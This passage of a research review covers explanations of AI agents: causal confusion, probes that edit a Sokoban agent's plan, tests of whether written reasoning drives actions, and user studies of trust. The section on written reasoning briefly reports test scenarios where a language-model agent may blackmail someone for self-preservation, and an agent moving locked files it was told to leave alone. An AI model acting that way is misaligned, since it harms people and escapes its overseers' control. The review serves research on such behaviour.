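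3. Let the agent act from there for a few steps and record its reward.
4. Repeat this with policies that had no access to certain features during training.
5. Flag the state if one of these policies does much better than the agent.

The other policies are there because a change may simply make the task impossible. In that case, they would all fail too.

In a taxi game, the researchers added a description of the passenger that normally reveals the destination. They then made a policy depend on the description by scrambling the destination during training. The program found 16 critical states. It flagged four in which the taxi was about to drop off its passenger, one for each possible destination. It didn't flag the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter.

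In a traffic game, a policy was trained to watch the car in front and ignore the traffic light. The program flagged one of two critical states. If the car in front ran a red light, the agent followed it. But the agent also needs to watch that car to avoid hitting it, so a single ranking of features for the whole policy would hide the fact that the same feature is useful in one situation and misleading in another.

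Both tests were easier because the researchers had planted the confusion and knew which features to withhold. They tried four of the 32 possible feature sets in the taxi game and three of 64 in the traffic game. A person also had to work out which region of states each flag applied to. A flag doesn't prove that the agent relies on a false cue, since a policy with fewer features might do better only because its training went better.

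Da Costa Cunha and colleagues created a more extreme case in CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They added eight features that revealed the best action during training and became noise afterwards. An ordinary agent's score fell from 416 to 15. An agent that never received the extra features scored 500 both times. This is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen the right inputs for it.

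Causal confusion still affects current systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a standing hazard of imitation learning, and mentions driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Apart from repeatedly asking an expert what to do, which is laborious, each case has needed its own remedy, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one case works for another. Some researchers instead attribute such failures to covariate shift, meaning that the agent's own actions lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. Under either account, an explanation must include the false cue, because the policy uses it.

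A successful prediction about the environment isn't necessarily evidence about the agent. In one MicroRTS game, Zhang and colleagues' graph implied that more blue Heavy units would mean fewer red ones. They simulated the change, and a blue Heavy unit did destroy a red one. Anyone who knows the rules would expect this result, and it would be just as true with a different agent playing.

### Steadier than random

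The two CartPole agents in da Costa Cunha and colleagues' study would make a good test for any explanation method. A faithful method should attribute much of the first agent's behavior to the added features and none of the second's. However, the researchers evaluated their own method in a separate experiment without those features.

The method trains a network f to predict the next state from the current state s and action a. The score of feature i is the average size of the gradient:

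Iᵢ = E[|∂f(s, a)/∂sᵢ|]

The paper calls these scores causal explanations and reports that they varied 82% less across similar states than random scores did. The variance was 0.003 in CartPole, compared with 0.076 for random scores, and 0.023 in LunarLander, compared with 0.074.

Almost any method would pass this test, because random scores agree from one state to the next only by chance. An ordinary gradient or Shapley value for the same agent would have been a useful baseline. Stability is also weak evidence that scores are correct, as it was for saliency maps.

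The main problem is that the formula doesn't contain the policy, and a better baseline wouldn't fix that. The network f describes how the cart and pole move. If we replaced the trained agent with one that pushed the cart at random, the scores in any given state would be the same, as long as f had learned the same physics. The researchers take the high score for the pole's angle as a sign that the method finds the features that matter. The angle does affect where the pole goes next, but an agent that ignored it would get the same explanation. The high accuracy of the network's next-state predictions, which had an average correlation of 0.997, likewise shows only how well f models the cart and pole.

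### Editing a plan inside the network

Changing an agent's surroundings can show researchers which inputs it responds to, but not what it computes between input and action. A claim such as "it went left because it plans to push the box from the other side" is about that computation. To test it, researchers have to find the plan inside the network and alter it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent.

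Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The classifiers described earlier, called probes, read the agent's planned steps and box pushes from these numbers. For a square with stored numbers g, a probe gives each possible answer k (a direction, or "never") the score

lₖ = wₖ · g

When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate, which suggests the network keeps improving its plan during the wait.

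A probe shows that the information is there, but the agent might not use it. The researchers therefore used the probe's own weights to change the plan:

g′ = g + wₖ

They designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random vectors of about the same size. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each type:

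| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are a strong baseline because they show how often any disturbance of that size sends the agent the long way round. For boxes in the first layer, the probe's vectors added only about 25 percentage points to this baseline. The random results also varied between repetitions, with standard deviations of up to 38 points.

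The experiment shows that the agent acts on the decoded information. It is weaker evidence that the agent compares plans, because the researchers added the "never" vector at every step and the agent might have avoided those squares as it would avoid a wall. In their published examples, however, the whole decoded plan switches to the long route. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples in which it drops a route that turns out to be blocked.

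The timing during training also fits, since the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time around the time the probes could decode its plans well.

### Does written reasoning cause the action?

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, but the action may have causes other than the reasons they give. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a direct test in which the experimenter changes the factors the model cited as decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies.

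Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a similar experiment on an agent that has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether a certain file was locked. Using its own reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when the file was unlocked and in none when it was locked. Without reasoning, it moved the file in 18 and 4 pairs, respectively. "I moved it because it was unlocked" would therefore have been a fair explanation of the agent's behaviour when it reasoned.

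The researchers then swapped the reasoning between the two histories. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked file, the agent moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though its history still contained the correct information. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed made a difference in at most two pairs.

The content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. In a separate set of 400 saved situations, when Qwen3-8B did not reason, 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. This share was 47% with a row of dots as long as the reasoning, 32% with an accurate table of the locks, and 6% with the model's own reasoning.

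However, no single sentence seems to have caused the effect. When the researchers edited only the statements about the lock in the reasoning, the agent's move changed in just one pair. The action seems to follow the reasoning's overall conclusion and plan, so the sentence that looks like the reason may have little influence of its own.

The result also depends on the model and the task. In a harder version, the file's lock changed once during the episode, and the agent had to work out the lock's current state. Swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

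*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares changes to the text with changes to the network's internal activity. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, has to fetch a key and reach a goal on a small grid. When given part of the reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from that decision and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen. Adding one sentence that recommended the agent's second choice always changed the preferred action when the agent had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7. When that probability was 0.95 or above, the sentence still changed the preferred action in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases.

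Changing the agent's internal activity had much less effect. The researchers could decode how settled the agent's choice was from its activity over the last 12 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning. But adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activity at those positions in one layer worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

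In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues decoded a route and then changed that route. Okcu and colleagues decoded how settled the choice was, but then tried to change which action the agent chose. These may depend on different parts of the network's activity, so the two results contrast less sharply than they seem to. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result applies only to the layers and edits they tested.

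Both studies of altered reasoning asked for an action straight after the altered text, so the agent had little chance to reconsider. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) instead let the model continue reasoning. They generated many continuations from the same point and measured how a sentence changed the distribution of outcomes. They found that inserting text the model hadn't written had small and unstable effects compared with selecting from its own continuations.

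When this method was applied to test scenarios in which a language-model agent may blackmail someone, sentences about self-preservation in the agent's reasoning had little effect on whether it did. "It blackmailed someone to protect itself" would therefore be a doubtful explanation, even though that reasoning appears to support it.

An agent's reasoning can influence its action and still be partly a product of a leaning it already had. In Okcu and colleagues' experiment, the agent's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the agent explicitly committed to an action in the text, it did so a median of 523 tokens after its preference had settled.

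*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that researchers could detect whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine or calculator, before it wrote any reasoning. When they altered its internal activity to reverse the decision, the model often justified the new choice instead of resisting it, so its stated reasons left out the intervention that caused the change.

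## Do people understand agents better with causal explanations?

An explanation can match the agent closely and still fail because people misread it, so researchers also test explanations on people. They measure understanding by asking participants to predict what the agent will do or to say what it is trying to achieve. They usually use questionnaires to measure satisfaction (how good people find the explanation), and most also use them to measure trust (how willing people are to rely on the agent). An explanation can improve any one of these without improving the others.

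### Predicting the next move

Madumal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that causal explanations help. They tested their action influence model on 120 people, who watched 15-second clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and could ask why it took an action or why it didn't take a different one. One group of 30 got answers from the model, along with the relevant part of the causal graph. A second group got a more detailed graph. A third got relevant-variable explanations, an older type that names a variable the action is likely to increase. The fourth got no explanations.

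Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned none.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, detailed graph | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The first group did significantly better than the group with no explanations (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034). The group given the detailed graph did not do significantly better than either, so there was no sign that the extra detail helped. The p-values here come from the paper's table of comparisons, because its text swaps them.

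Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from the clips. The averages hardly changed when "I don't know" earned no points. Scored this way, people got about 68% of predictions right with causal explanations and 53% without explanations. They did slightly worse on the half of the clips that required them to combine causal chains they had seen separately.

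The experiment doesn't show which part of the causal explanation helped. Unlike the relevant-variable explanations, the causal explanation included a chain of effects, a goal and an answer to "why not?".

*Distal Explanations*, the follow-up that added the agent's likely later action to the explanations, gives weaker support to plain causal explanations. Its 90 participants each went through three scenarios, one with no explanation, one with a causal explanation and one with a distal explanation, and made four predictions in each. In the shared building task, they worked alongside the agent and chose what they themselves should do next.

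| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% correct | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Shared building task | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than none in all three scenarios, but better than plain causal explanations only in the shared task. Plain causal explanations were significantly better than none only in the fighting scenario, and only in a test that treated each participant's four answers as independent. A t-test on the scores gave p = 0.056. With four questions per person instead of eight, the study may have been too small to detect the earlier effect.

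The researchers don't know why distal explanations did so well in the shared task. The explanations may have nearly given away the answer, because they name the action that the agent's current action makes possible, and participants had to choose the action that would best support the agent.

### Causal graphs against feature importance

Neither StarCraft II experiment included a saliency map, so neither can show that causal explanations are better than saliency maps. Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison, but with only eight people, all experienced strategy game players. The participants answered multiple-choice questions about MicroRTS, using either a local causal graph from CausalXRL or SHAP values. They got 8 out of 8 right with the graphs and 4 out of 8 with the SHAP values.

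The totals suggest that each expert answered one question of each kind. If so, four did better with the graph and none did worse. Even if the two explanations were equally helpful, four such differences would all favor the same explanation one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and say they didn't design the study for statistical comparisons.

The experts with SHAP values could also look back at earlier states of the game, while those with graphs couldn't. This probably favoured SHAP, if anything, but it means that the explanations weren't the only difference between the two conditions. The questions may have favoured the graphs. For one, the experts had to say which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. CausalXRL's graphs show these effects as arrows between unit types, whereas SHAP values show how much each feature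 contributed to an output. One expert thought a loop in the graph was a contradiction until the experimenter explained that it showed a trade-off between two types of unit.

A larger study by Nashed, Goldman and colleagues also included a form of feature importance, though it measured only preferences. They showed 189 people three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, participants ranked seven one-sentence explanations of what the car had just done. Four came from the researchers' causal method, which can cite features of the state, rewards, transition probabilities or the values of future states. The other three came from older methods:

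- The first changes a feature of the state and measures how much the state's value changes, which makes it a feature-importance method.
- The second looks at how often the agent can expect to reach states with very high or low rewards.
- The third reports how likely different events are.

People preferred the causal explanation to the older one whenever both cited the same kind of information. They liked causal explanations based on state features or future values best, followed by the feature-importance explanation in third place, then causal explanations based on rewards and transition probabilities. Their preferences therefore depended on both the information in an explanation and the method used to produce it.

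The causal explanations may also have done better because they were more complete. In one clip, the feature-importance explanation for a move to the right lane was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation also included the facts that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty. Most people would prefer the causal explanation, but the study didn't test whether it helped participants predict the car's behaviour.

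*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature-importance scores with two kinds of counterfactual explanation, but for AI-assisted decisions, not for an agent acting by itself. For the delivery robot, a point counterfactual might be "it would have driven fast if the obstacle had been 4 metres away", while an interval counterfactual would give a range, such as "at least 3 metres away". Only the interval version significantly improved both understanding and demonstrated trust compared with no explanation. This doesn't establish that interval counterfactuals are better than feature-importance scores, because one method can differ significantly from the control group, and another fall short, without the two differing significantly from each other.

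### What people get from a saliency map

Most experiments with saliency maps leave out causal explanations. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three Pacman agents with different rewards and showed 133 people short clips of the agents playing. Some people saw ordinary play, and others saw important moments, in which the agent's best action was worth much more than its second best. Half of each group also saw saliency maps over the clips. The saliency method works backwards through the network to divide the value of the chosen action among the pixels.

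Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing them for wrong ones. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they wanted to play for them, earning a bonus if they chose the better player.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Ordinary play | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
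| Important moments | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing better clips clearly improved the object scores, but adding saliency maps did not significantly improve results in either task. With ordinary clips, the maps seem to have lowered the object scores. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. However, people who saw important moments with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088). The maps helped them notice that the agents attended mostly to the area around Pacman.

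Huber and colleagues also review earlier experiments. In two studies of image classifiers, saliency maps helped people predict the classifier's decision, but people were still right only about 60% of the time. Two studies that asked people to predict an agent's actions found no clear advantage from saliency maps. The chess players did solve more puzzles with SARFA's maps, but they were using the maps to find a good move and weren't asked to predict the program's behaviour.

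A newer study was less favourable to SARFA. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from a single game screen and an explanation, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

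| Explanation | Goals identified |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Statement of its next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

With the saliency maps, people did no better than chance, but they weren't guessing at random, since the most common answer for every goal was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, 37 of 100 answers were that it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people expect a network to focus on whatever a person with the same goal would, and are misled when it doesn't.

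The two explanations that described the future did best, which fits the results for distal explanations. The reward chart's advantage came almost entirely from the agent whose goal was to lose a life, since only that agent predicted negative rewards. SARFA was at a disadvantage because it is designed to explain a single move. An action influence model would probably do well on this test because its answers include a goal. But the goal comes from the researcher's graph, so the model would give the same answer for an agent that had learned to pursue a different goal.

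### Feeling that one understands

Participants' ratings of their understanding are a poor substitute for testing it. In Towers and colleagues' study, people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they identified the right goal. When the explanation stated only the next action, participants' more confident answers were less likely to be right.

The StarCraft II study found a mismatch in the other direction. On a five-point scale, people rated causal explanations significantly higher than relevant-variable explanations, by 0.74 points for satisfaction and 1.01 points for sufficient detail. The causal group also predicted the agent's actions better than the other groups, but didn't report understanding the agent significantly better. Relevant-variable explanations got slightly lower ratings than no explanation.

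The ratings agreed more closely with the predictions in the follow-up. In the shared building task, distal explanations received the top score for understanding in 42% of ratings, compared with 19% for plain causal ones. Scores on this measure did not differ significantly in the other two scenarios.

Gyevnar and colleagues compared CEMA's explanations of a self-driving car with explanations written by people. In a first survey, 54 people watched animated traffic scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In a second, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations and the best human ones from 1 to 5. The average rating was about 3.3, and human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's. The researchers report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), although a standard error of 0.08 would normally give a p-value of about 0.05. They printed CEMA's explanations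 in bold for half of the raters. Among the other half, CEMA's explanations scored 0.22 points higher than the human ones, a significant difference.

CEMA can therefore generate explanations that people like about as much as ones written by other non-experts. But the human writers had to guess the car's reasons from an animation, so similar ratings aren't evidence that CEMA's explanations are correct. The study also didn't compare these explanations with saliency maps or feature-importance scores.

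### Trust in an agent that deserves it

Researchers often treat more trust as a benefit, but this depends on the agent. Huber and colleagues use the term "appropriate trust" for trust that matches what a system can really do. Suppose a supervisor can accept or reject each of the delivery robot's plans, and 80 out of 100 plans are good:

| Explanation | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | All plans accepted |
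|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% |
| Persuasive | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 94% |
| Informative | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78% |

The persuasive explanation produces the most trust, but supervisors who see it let through nine times as many bad plans as those who see the informative one. A questionnaire about general trust would therefore favour the wrong explanation. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to include some bad plans and record what the supervisor does with them.

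Madumal and colleagues found that causal explanations had no significant effect on any of four measures of trust: whether people had confidence in the agent, and whether they found it predictable, reliable and safe. They suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent isn't a trustworthy StarCraft II player. In the second case, leaving trust unchanged would be the right result for an explanation.

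In the CEMA study, half of the participants filled in the trust questionnaire before reading any explanations and half filled it in afterwards. The second group's trust was 0.11 points higher, with a standard error of 0.05. But only 5 of the 30 explanations for each scenario came from CEMA, and each person rated a random ten. On average, fewer than two of those ten were CEMA's, so we can't attribute this small difference to CEMA's explanations in particular.

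Gyevnar and colleagues also report that people who rated CEMA's explanations higher trusted self-driving cars more. A favourable attitude to the technology might explain both, since people with previous experience of self-driving cars reported more trust and tended to rate CEMA higher.

An explanation can raise trust in an agent that fails. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to make coffee in a simulated kitchen whose layout never changed. They then moved, blocked or removed objects, and showed 70 people snapshots of the agent failing or struggling in four scenarios. For 37 of the people, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see to choose the right action.

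Singh and colleagues report that these images made people significantly better at identifying what had gone wrong. This is useful because a user could then put the object back. But the task may have been easier than a real diagnosis. The agent knew only one layout, so the images probably resembled the kitchen before anyone had tampered with it, and participants could look for the difference.

The same people also reported more trust in the agent. That would make sense if they now trusted it in an undisturbed kitchen and distrusted it in a rearranged one, but a general trust score doesn't separate the two cases. The choice between Pacman agents is a better measure because anyone who trusts the weaker player misses a bonus, though only of ten cents. The bike-sharing study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, notes that earlier researchers had applied counterfactual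 explanations of reinforcement-learning agents only in simple environments such as Gridworld and Atari games. Mistakes in those environments have little effect on the user.

Trust can also be misplaced when the agent usually performs well but the explanation is wrong. Passengers in the car that brakes for its dashboard light might hear that it brakes to avoid hitting pedestrians. This explanation would be clear and reassuring, and it would help them predict the car's behaviour as long as the light worked, but it would give them no reason to worry about a broken bulb. A saliency map that highlighted the light might make them safer by lowering their trust.
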